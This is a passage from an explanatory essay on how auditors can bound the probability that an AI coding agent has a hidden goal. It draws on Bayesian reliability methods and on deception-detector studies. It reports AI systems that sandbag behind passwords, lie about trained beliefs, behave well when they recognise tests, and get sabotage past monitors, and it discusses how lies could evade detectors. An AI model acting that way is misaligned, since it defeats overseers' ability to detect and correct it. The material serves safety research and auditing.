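For the broad claim, an audit gives a single result for the agent, pass or fail. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that the agent has a hidden goal. Let $\beta$ be the audit's false negative rate, the share of dangerous systems that pass, and let $\alpha$ be its false positive rate, the share of safe systems that fail.

An agent can pass in two ways. It can be dangerous and slip through, which has probability $\pi\beta$, or it can be safe and pass correctly, which has probability $(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)$. The probability that an agent is dangerous, given that it passed, is the share of passes that come from dangerous agents:

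$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With a hypothetical prior of 20%, a false negative rate of 5% and no false alarms, the probability that an agent is dangerous after it passes the audit is 1.2%. If the audit also wrongly failed a quarter of the safe agents, that probability would be 1.6%. False alarms therefore make a pass slightly weaker evidence of safety, and they also lead the company to reject safe agents.

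The auditor could calculate the 5% for the narrow claim from the number of clean tasks. No such calculation exists for hidden goals, so the auditor has to measure the false negative rate on systems known to be dangerous, or assume it.

#### Likelihood ratios

The same rule is easier to use with odds. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds:

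$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the example where all safe agents pass, the ratio for a pass is 0.05, and the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0125, which is again a probability of 1.2%. If a quarter of the safe agents fail, the ratio for a fail is 0.95 / 0.25, or 3.8. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.95, so an agent that fails has only a 49% chance of having a hidden goal. A company might reasonably investigate such an agent before scrapping it.

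An agent with a harmful goal that is waiting for a better opportunity would do ordinary tasks just as a safe agent would. Clean results on those tasks therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change the probability that the agent has such a goal. If that probability was 20% before testing, it is still 20% after 30,000 clean results, or after 30 million. To learn anything about the goal, the auditor needs a test that would show a difference between the two agents, either in their behavior or in their internal workings.

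### Why more tests stop helping

Likelihood ratios multiply when tests are independent. If a second audit also passed only 5% of the dangerous agents that had passed the first, the odds would fall to 0.000625 and the probability to 0.06%. A third such audit would lower the probability to 0.003%. With enough independent tests, an auditor could reach almost any target.

But some dangerous systems might pass every test in the programme, perhaps because they behave well whenever they recognise a test. Call their share of all dangerous systems the evading share, $u$. However many tests the auditor adds, the false negative rate of the whole programme cannot fall below $u$. If every safe system passes, the probability of danger after a pass is therefore at least

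$$\frac{\pi u}{\pi u + 1 - \pi}.$$

With a prior of 20%, an evading share of 10% leaves a 2.4% probability that the agent is dangerous, and an evading share of 1% leaves 0.25%. The table shows how quickly the probability approaches the floor if each test independently catches half of the dangerous agents that can be caught. All figures are invented.

| Tests passed | No evading systems | Evading share 1% | Evading share 10% |
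|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 0.27% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 0.25% | 2.4% |

After one test, the columns are almost the same, so early results are little help in estimating the evading share. After ten tests, if the evading share were 10%, an auditor who assumed that no system could evade the tests would report a probability about 100 times too low. The auditor couldn't detect this mistake from the results, because an evading agent and a safe one have the same record.

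The floor can fall only if the evading share or the prior falls. To lower the probability from a prior of 20% to 0.1%, the auditor would need an evading share of at most 0.4%. More tests of the same kind would not reduce the evading share, but a test that works differently might catch some of the evaders.

Ten tests with the same blind spot are not ten independent tests. Suppose each test misses 10% of dangerous systems. If the misses were independent, a dangerous system would pass all ten tests 1 time in 10 billion. If all ten tests miss the same systems, it would pass them all 1 time in 10. In that second case, if the prior probability of danger is 20%, the probability after ten passes would be 2.4%. An auditor who multiplied the ten error rates would understate that probability by a factor of about a billion.

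Repeated runs of one test can fail together in the same way. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each result may depend on the one before. In the extreme case, every result repeats the first. A system that fails slightly more than 1 time in 10,000 then has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

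### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule requires a prior, and few assessors could defend an exact one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that this software has no dangerous fault". The assessor then calculates which prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

The method grew partly out of a dispute in the early 1990s about Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Software ran the reactor's primary protection system, which was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for the simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted this. As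 Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), some of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

They worked out when that reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor believes with confidence $1-x$ that the failure rate is below $y$. The worst prior consistent with this puts the rate at exactly $y$ if the assessor is right, and at 100% if the assessor is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

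$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

To claim an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need to be 99.91% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who was only 99% sure could claim no better than about 1 in 100, because the 1% doubt adds far more to the bound than the 1 in 10,000 rate does.

Doubt can dominate in less extreme cases too. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, while the other 10% have one on 1 flight in 100. A passenger on a new model, knowing nothing else about it, faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that risk assessments should state more explicitly the chance that the original assessment was wrong. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant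 as cases where it was badly wrong.

#### What clean runs add

Clean runs improve these results quickly because they rule out the very high failure rates that the worst prior allows. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,700. More testing can never bring it below 1 in 2,000, because the assessor hasn't specified how likely the lower failure rates are.

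An assessor who thinks that the system may have no dangerous fault at all can go further. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that it is fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that the worst prior then gives all the remaining belief, $1-\theta$, to a single failure rate $q$. The chance of surviving $n$ independent runs is then $\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n$, as in the aircraft-software formula from Rushby and colleagues. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure on the next run is

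$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n} \;\le\; \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\; q\,(1-q)^n.$$

The right-hand side leaves out a positive term from the denominator, so it can only be too high. The next step is to find the value of $q$ that makes it largest. A system that nearly always fails would almost never have survived the tests, and one that nearly never fails is little threat on the next run. The worst rate lies in between, at $q = 1/(n+1)$, where a faulty system would fail about once in the whole test. It then survives with a probability of about $1/e$, or 37%, and $q(1-q)^n$ is just under $1/(en)$. This gives

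$$P(\text{failure on the next run}) \;<\; \frac{1-\theta}{\theta} \times \frac{1}{en}.$$

For 90% prior confidence and 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 4 in 100,000. Bishop and colleagues' exact calculation gives 3.9 in 100,000. The table shows the bound for other cases.

| Prior confidence in fault-freeness | After 1,000 clean runs | After 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 82,000 |
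| 90% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 730,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 8.1 million |

With 30,000 clean tasks and 90% prior confidence, the company's expected number of leaks in a year of 10 million tasks would be at most about 14. The clean tasks alone gave a bound of 1,000. The improvement comes from the prior, so the company would have to justify the 90%.

#### Predicting a whole year

The worst prior depends on the question. The bound above covers the next run, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using it to calculate the chance of many runs without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo solve that problem separately. With 90% prior confidence and 30,000 clean tasks, the chance of completing the next 30,000 without a leak is at least 97%. For the next 10 million, the lower bound is barely above 90%, because so small a test provides little evidence about faults that would show up only over a much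 longer period.

Rushby and colleagues suggest that this is roughly how confidence in a new aircraft grows. Regulators need enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet, and those months of flying then support a longer period with a larger fleet. The company could do the same by letting the agent double its total number of tasks at each stage. Nine doublings from 30,000 would cover the 10 million, and as long as no leak occurred, each stage would begin with at least a 97% chance of finishing without one. The chance of completing all nine without a leak could still be close to 90%. Working in stages might let the company find a fault after 100,000 tasks instead of several million, if its grader noticed the leak.

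One failure undoes much of this if the assessor has stated only a confidence that the system is fault-free. The system is then certainly faulty, and because the assessor has stated nothing about how often a faulty system fails, the worst case is that it fails every time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the assessor also has to state beliefs about ranges of low failure rates to get a useful result. Even then, assuming the worst case requires many more tests. If every failure rate is equally likely at first, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to predict with 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. Under the worst prior that assigns the same probabilities to three ranges of failure rate, the same prediction takes 46,861.

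Assumptions that sound cautious can also make the result too optimistic. An assessor might assume that a faulty agent would leak in half its tasks. After ten clean tasks, a fault would then seem very unlikely, because such an agent would pass all ten only about 1 time in 1,000. Strigini and Povyakalo make this point about software in general. It applies to deception too, because an auditor who assumes that any agent with a hidden goal would often misbehave will be too reassured by a clean record.

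#### Whether a coding agent fits the method

The formula assumes that the system may have no fault and that a faulty system fails independently from run to run. Neither of the company's claims clearly meets both conditions. Leaks on randomly drawn tasks may be close to independent, but an agent that picks its words partly at random is unlikely to have a leak rate of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao, writing about self-driving cars, say that software relying on machine learning can't be expected to be fault-free.

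Strigini and Povyakalo offer a partial answer by replacing the claim of "no fault" with a claim of a very low failure rate. If the company could defend 90% confidence that the agent leaks in fewer than 1 in 100 million tasks, the bounds in the table would hardly change. But the 30,000 clean tasks do not support that confidence.

An agent may have no hidden goal, so some prior confidence that it has none is reasonable. But an agent with a hidden goal could behave well in every test for the same reason, so its results would be far from independent.

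### How clean runs can lower confidence

More clean test runs normally raise confidence that a system is safe. Salako and Zhao found that if the assessor has any doubt about whether the tests are independent, worst-case confidence can eventually fall as clean runs accumulate. In their examples, assessors were initially between 60% and 83% confident that a system failed on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. Each assigned a 5% probability to the results being positively correlated, meaning that successes tend to cluster. With more clean tests, their worst-case confidence rose to a peak and then tended towards zero.

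A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Before testing the coding agent, an auditor assigns probabilities to three possibilities. There is a 75% chance that the agent is good and leaks in 1 in 100,000 tasks. There is a 20% chance that it is bad and leaks in 1 in 1,000 tasks, in a way the tests would reveal. There is a 5% chance that it is bad and the tests have a blind spot that hides every leak.

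| Clean tasks | Probability that the agent is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |
| 1 million | Under 0.1% |

A few thousand tasks without a leak rule out a bad agent that the tests can catch. After that, either the agent is good or the tests cannot reveal leaks. Even a good agent should leak about ten times in a million tasks, and its chance of never leaking is about 1 in 22,000, whereas tests that cannot reveal leaks would always show none. A million tasks without a leak therefore point to a problem with the tests, such as tasks that are too easy or a grader that misses failures.

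The fall depends on the assumption that even a good agent leaks sometimes. In Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor of a simple nuclear protection system believes that it may have no faults at all. Clean runs then do not count against the good system, and confidence levels off instead of falling. Its limit is

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-b)\,\varphi},$$

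where $\theta$ is the prior confidence in fault-freeness, $b$ is the failure rate that the claim excludes and $\varphi$ is the prior probability of positive correlation. With $\theta$ at 80%, $\varphi$ at 2% and a very small $b$, the limit is 97.6%, which leaves a 2.4% doubt. This is the same as the floor for a prior of 20% and an evading share of 10%, because 10% of 20% is also 2%. An evading system is, in effect, one whose test results are perfectly correlated.

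The result is a worst case, so an assessor with good evidence that the tests are independent need not accept it. Salako and Zhao recommend looking for faults in the testing when confidence starts to fall. They found that a few observed failures can sometimes give more confidence than none, because failures scattered among many successes are evidence against strong correlation. An auditor who saw three leaks in a million tasks would at least know that the grader can detect leaks.

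### Where the prior for deception should come from

The choice of prior can matter more than the tests. If 10% of agents with hidden goals evade every test, an auditor who starts with a 1% probability that the system has hidden goals can't get below 0.1% through testing, and one who starts at 50% can't get below 9%. For aircraft software, Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate the prior confidence that a system has no faults. Researchers could ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given standard would ever fail because of a certain kind of fault, or they could count how many such systems had been in use without failing. They noted that both approaches have weaknesses. The disagreement over deception is between the same two approaches.

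Outsiders can check a prior based on counting. Strigini and Povyakalo accept a series of earlier products, made by the same organisation with the same process, as grounds for confidence in the next one. Suppose a developer has trained 20 models in much the same way and found no hidden goal in any of them. Even if all 20 were truly free of hidden goals, and the new model were a random draw from the same population, the 95% upper limit on the share of models with hidden goals would be 14%, which is too high to support a prior of 1%.

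The labels are a more serious problem. The developer knows only that its 20 models passed its tests, so it labels as safe any model that evaded them. Like a grader of unknown sensitivity, but applied to whole models instead of tasks, these tests give no bound. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that nobody can be certain past products were fault-free, but say that stringent scrutiny and a long operating life can still make very low failure rates likely. This works less well for a hidden goal, because a model could pass the scrutiny and operate for a long time without acting on it. New models may also differ from old ones in the abilities that make deception possible.

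Those who prefer expert judgement can argue that the record of earlier models is the wrong evidence to use. Whether a model has a hidden goal depends on how its developers trained it, what the training rewarded and whether the model can plan around its overseers. An expert can examine all of these in the new model, but a count of earlier models does not account for them. If the developer had rewarded the new model for results that required concealment, its predecessors' clean record would be a weak reason to trust it.

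However, experts may be bad at turning such knowledge into a number. Unlike weather forecasters, they do not soon learn whether their predictions were right, and Strigini and Povyakalo think people seldom judge probabilities well without such feedback. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging whether a system is completely correct than estimating a tiny failure rate. But they have in mind an expert assessing a simple system with some formal proof of correctness, and a large language model is not simple and has no such proof.

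An auditor can also give the result for a range of priors instead of choosing one. People who disagree about the prior may still agree about how much the tests should change it. The table assumes that every safe system passes, and gives the lowest probability of a hidden goal that could remain no matter how many tests a system passes.

| Prior probability of a hidden goal | Evading share 1% | Evading share 10% | Evading share 50% |
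|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 80% | 3.8% | 29% | 67% |

The auditor still has to cap the range of priors below 100%, because no test can change the mind of a reader who is already certain that the agent is dangerous. Salako and Muhammad discuss a similar problem, in which the worst-case chance of future success stays at zero however many successes the assessor has seen. They argue that this is not excessive caution, because the assessor has offered no evidence strong enough to rule out the worst case. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to leave out the bottom row of the table has to explain why a prior of 80% is too high.

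Past models can help set a lower bound on the prior, because hidden goals that developers have found and confirmed count even if others went unnoticed. If a developer had found such goals in 2 of its last 20 models, a prior of 1% for the next model would be hard to defend, since at that rate the chance of two or more cases in 20 models is less than 2%. Finding no cases supports a low prior only if the developer can also show that its tests would have found them.

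## Measuring a deception detector's error rates

To show that its tests would have found a hidden goal, a developer has to run them on systems known to have one and count the misses. If the tests catch all of $n$ independent cases, the 95% upper limit on their false negative rate is about $3/n$, as it was for leaks. An auditor who wants to lower the probability of deception from 20% to 0.1% can tolerate a false negative rate of at most 0.4%, so the tests would have to catch about 750 deceptive systems without missing one.

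Nobody has 750 such systems. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that this is the main obstacle to work on detectors. In most studies, researchers therefore use substitutes. They either instruct a model to lie or train a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known flaw for testing detection methods. With either substitute, it can be unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone.

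### Why the examples are hard to label

A model that makes a false statement may only be responding to a cue rather than planning to deceive. For example, researchers have trained models to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and this may be just a habit. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector that works on such models might miss planned deception, because the two kinds of behavior may have nothing in common inside the model.

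Other models may be role-playing when they say something false. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, which MASK would count as dishonest because it contradicted the facts in the model's instructions. But Gemini also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real applications. They caution that a model may not consider how realistic a scene is until someone asks.

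A prompt can also change what the model believes. Researchers commonly ask a question neutrally, take the answer as the model's belief, and count a later contradiction as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to give up that identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and a detector would have been right not to flag it.

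Wrong labels can push a measured false negative rate in either direction. An honest statement labelled as a lie raises the rate when a detector correctly passes it, while theatrical lies may lower the rate because they may be easier to catch than serious ones. The effect could be large in Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025 to test detectors on both instructed and trained lies. In one of its settings, a model answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question seems harmless. Smith and colleagues tried an early version on Gemma 3 27B, which often chose a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so on purpose. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had another model check this setting's labels for Llama 3.3 70B. The second model disagreed with 13% of the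 "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. If every disagreement reflected a wrong label, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find none of them sufficient alone.

Researchers could look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it aims to mislead anyone. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. But the researchers still have to know what the model believes, and role-play and habit cause the same confusion as before. A falsehood detector also isn't designed to flag an agent that misleads someone with carefully chosen true statements.

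This approach has worked where someone can check the answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied replies to harmful requests that look dangerous but are deliberately wrong, such as a recipe from QwQ-32B that lists nonexistent chemicals. These replies fooled every judge in the study that read only the output. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and tested them on maths problems that the model was told to answer wrongly. In larger models, the probes reliably separated deliberate mistakes from correct answers. Because these models were lying on request, the result is weak evidence about lies a model learns in training.

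Another option is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, labeling the response deceptive is fairly safe. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest, so the test set cannot distinguish a detector of deception in general from one that detects only deception stated in the chain of thought. Future models might also disguise their reasoning as ordinary text or reason without words.

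Researchers can try to avoid guessing what a model believes by training a known belief into it. They still have to check that the training produced a belief and not a habit, using the same methods they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can't check by asking it. Smith and colleagues see promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

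Researchers could also study agents at work, because an agent's actions can contradict what it tells people. But an agent's actions usually have more possible explanations than a reply in a short conversation does. Smith and colleagues also think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings.

The last workaround is to train a detector on simple lies and hope it also catches strategic ones. It might, but nobody could show this without the missing examples, and a developer would want that evidence before delaying a release because of the detector's result.

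### Model organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to build better examples of lying models. They count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, even if the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that is also unreliable when answering questions about itself. The ordinary version falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives and training.

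The researchers trained 13 new organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models that reason in writing. The organisms have seven hidden behaviours between them. One replies as though the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English but not in other languages. To make each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour, gave them to the base model, and collected its responses to about 2,000 questions. Another model made small corrections to the responses, and the researchers then trained the base model to respond in the same way without the instructions.

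To check the organisms' beliefs, the researchers searched the written reasoning and discarded any response that showed no clear sign of the trained belief. For the gender and maths organisms, they also wrote new tasks that didn't mention the belief but where it would matter. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires choosing between a masculine and a feminine form. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. An earlier organism from Liars' Bench, trained to believe that the user is a man, did so in 49%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. Even a fully consistent organism would score below 100%, because it can sometimes answer well without using the belief.

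#### How the four detectors performed

Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were instructed to lie about trivia. All four tended to do better on more capable models. The researchers then asked the 13 organisms directly about their hidden behaviours and added control questions that an organism should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's age.

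The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | What it reads | Instructed lies | Trained lies | False negative rate plus false positive rate, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 96% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 70% |
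| Unrelated questions | The model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Reasoning judge | Written reasoning and answer | 0.97 and 0.95 on the two base models | 0.82 | 36% |

The last column follows from the definition of balanced accuracy, since the two error rates add up to twice the difference between balanced accuracy and 1. The first three detectors use thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If the false positive rate was also 1% on these questions, the Did-You-Lie probe missed 69% of the trained lies and the Apollo probe missed 95%. If the audit consisted of a single denial, passing the Did-You-Lie probe would lower a 20% prior probability of deception only to about 15%.

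To test whether the training or the kind of lie caused the low scores, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 the gender instructions as a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored near chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused the drop in its score.

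The reasoning judge was another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript and rated its confidence that the organism had lied. It scored 0.82 partly because the researchers, when making the organisms, kept only training responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. On Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning, the same judge scored 0.53 even on instructed lies.

Even with better detectors, 13 organisms would have been too few to establish a low miss rate. If a detector had caught all 13, and each were an independent draw from the systems that matter, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses would still be 21%. These organisms provide less information than 13 independent draws would, because they come from only seven designs and two closely related base models. Asking each organism more questions would not help much, for the same reason that repeated runs of one task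 do not count as extra trials.

### Checking the threshold

A detector gives each answer a score, and answers that score above a chosen threshold count as lies. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, which doesn't depend on the threshold. On the trained lies, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5 on either measure. Its scores partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold had been set on ordinary responses and didn't suit these questions.

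An error in the threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe in 2025, reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what appears to be a mistake in the released code. The probe scores each token in a response. The described method averages the scores within each response and sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all harmless responses and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it.

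Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies the same probe caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. Fewer lies exceeded the corrected threshold, so it must have been higher, and the original was probably flagging more than 1% of harmless responses. An auditor can catch this kind of error by running the detector on a new sample of harmless responses and counting how many it flags.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a transcript with probabilities. The study tested Jev on 44 benchmarks of misbehaviour by small open models. Jev ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886, but its average probability did not match how common the misbehaviour was in each benchmark, so no single threshold suited them all. The paper recommends fitting the threshold on ten labelled items. These are easy to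 get for flattery or leaked data, but an auditor does not have ten confirmed cases of strategic deception. None of the four deception benchmarks in the study had labels that met its standard for validation.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, a red team prepares models, and a blue team that doesn't know how they were made has to find out what is wrong with them. For a game about hidden objectives published in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, and to refuse to admit doing so. The resulting model organism also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of its training, and Cooney and colleagues count this among the strongest evidence of belief in any model organism. But one organism is not enough to estimate a false negative rate, and the red team did not build harmless decoys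 to provoke false alarms.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team made five models. Two, based on Llama 3.3 70B, were sandbaggers, meaning they concealed what they could do. They imitated a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that performed normally but could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

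The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless decoys and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the decoys' habits also triggered them, and the team found the results hard to trust. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

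Taylor and colleagues warn that their results cannot support quantitative guarantees. When a detector misses one of two sandbaggers, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its false negative rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The red team was also trying to fool the blue team, so the game resembles sandbagging planted by a malicious developer more than sandbagging that arises by accident in training. Accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect, for example if the model reasons about it in writing, or harder, if the model adapts to the tests.

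The most useful result was that training on a single correct answer to a test question brought both sandbaggers back to full performance. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That may not matter when the claim is that a system is unable to do something, because the auditor wants to know the system's full ability whether or not it was hiding any. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of a goal. The method also does not work for hidden goals, because the auditor has no correct answer to train on.

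### When written reasoning becomes harder to read

The reasoning judge was the best of the four detectors, but it depends on models writing down what they are doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could sandbag without detection and sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing "a substantial decrease" from previous models.

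OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this to mean the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It stresses that the findings come mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

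That comparison is encouraging only if the monitor was about equally sensitive to both models. Halving its sensitivity would also have halved the number of flags, even if the amount of misbehaviour had stayed the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now includes a similar caution, added six days after release, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A judge's error rate measured on the Qwen organisms, or on last year's model, is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on Astra.

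### From an error rate to a claim about beliefs

Cooney and colleagues sketch how a measured false negative rate could support a claim about one model's beliefs, such as a probability below 5% that it believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. For the coding agent, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. A red team trains organisms that hold a known belief and deny it.
2. A blue team runs the detector on these denials and on honest answers, and measures both error rates.
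3. The auditor argues that the false negative rate for the coding agent is no higher than for the organisms.
4. The auditor asks the agent whether it has a hidden goal. The agent says no, and the detector does not flag the answer.
5. The auditor combines the error rates with a prior to get the probability that the denial was a lie.

With a prior of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%, a false negative rate of about 21% would bring the probability below 5%. Some detectors already meet that requirement on instructed lies. The best detector that did not read GLM 5.1's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, so at the same false positive rate it would miss about 17% of the lies. With a prior of 50%, the auditor would need a false negative rate of about 5%. These figures apply to the coding agent only if the error rate transfers from the organisms, which depends on several assumptions.

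The organisms' lies must be at least as hard to detect as the agent's. The red team must prove that each organism believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. The red team can therefore include only lies that some method can expose in some setting. If no current method can expose the agent's lies, the measured error rate will be too low. Cooney and colleagues do not know how much this matters, because nobody has worked out whether a lie that one method can detect is also easier for other methods to detect.

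The models also have to lie in the same way during the evaluation as they would in use. A capable model might recognise that people are testing a detector, tell lies that are easy to catch, and save subtler ones for later. Cooney and colleagues think researchers may be able to counter this by checking which lies evade the detector and training organisms to tell lies that do. Such training might weaken the evidence that the organism still holds the belief its lie contradicts.

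Another assumption is that the red team puts at least as much pressure on the detector as the agent's own training did. A company training a leading model uses far more computing power and data than a red team has, and that training might happen to favour lies that detectors miss. Letting the red team train directly against the detector could make up some of the difference, but nobody knows how much. Cooney and colleagues did not do this with their 13 organisms, so even the low scores in the table are for organisms that were not trained to evade the detectors.

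Even if all these assumptions held, the conclusion would be about what the agent believes. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has a misaligned goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, even when honest. The coding agent could therefore have a hidden goal, deny it and still pass a perfect lie detector. Because the company's broad claim is about goals, the company would also need evidence that the agent would know if it had such a goal. There is some reason to expect this for the most dangerous goals, because an agent may need to be aware of what it is doing to pursue a complex plan over many separate tasks without getting caught.

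Cooney and colleagues use "strong hope" for the idea that lie detectors could support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, and conclude that current methods are far from achieving this. Their "weak hope" is that a detector can be one auditing tool among many, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as misbehaviour in general. The Did-You-Lie probe's partial success on trained lies makes the weak hope more plausible. An auditor of the coding agent could use the probe to choose which answers to investigate first, and anything the investigation found would be evidence in its own right. If the probe flagged nothing, that would add very little to the case that the agent has no hidden goal.

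## Systems that behave differently when tested

The results of counting leaks or running a lie detector are evidence about next year only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests. It may behave differently by accident, because troublesome inputs are rarer in testing than in use, or by design, because an attacker or the agent itself takes account of the tests. A certificate therefore has to state which of these possibilities it covers.

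### Five assumptions about the adversary

The table starts with the weakest adversary. A certificate that covers only random faults is the easiest to earn and protects the buyer least.

| What the certificate assumes | Example in the coding agent | Evidence that still counts | Evidence that stops counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | It leaks in a small share of ordinary tasks, whether or not anyone is testing it | Clean tests on the usual mix of tasks | None |
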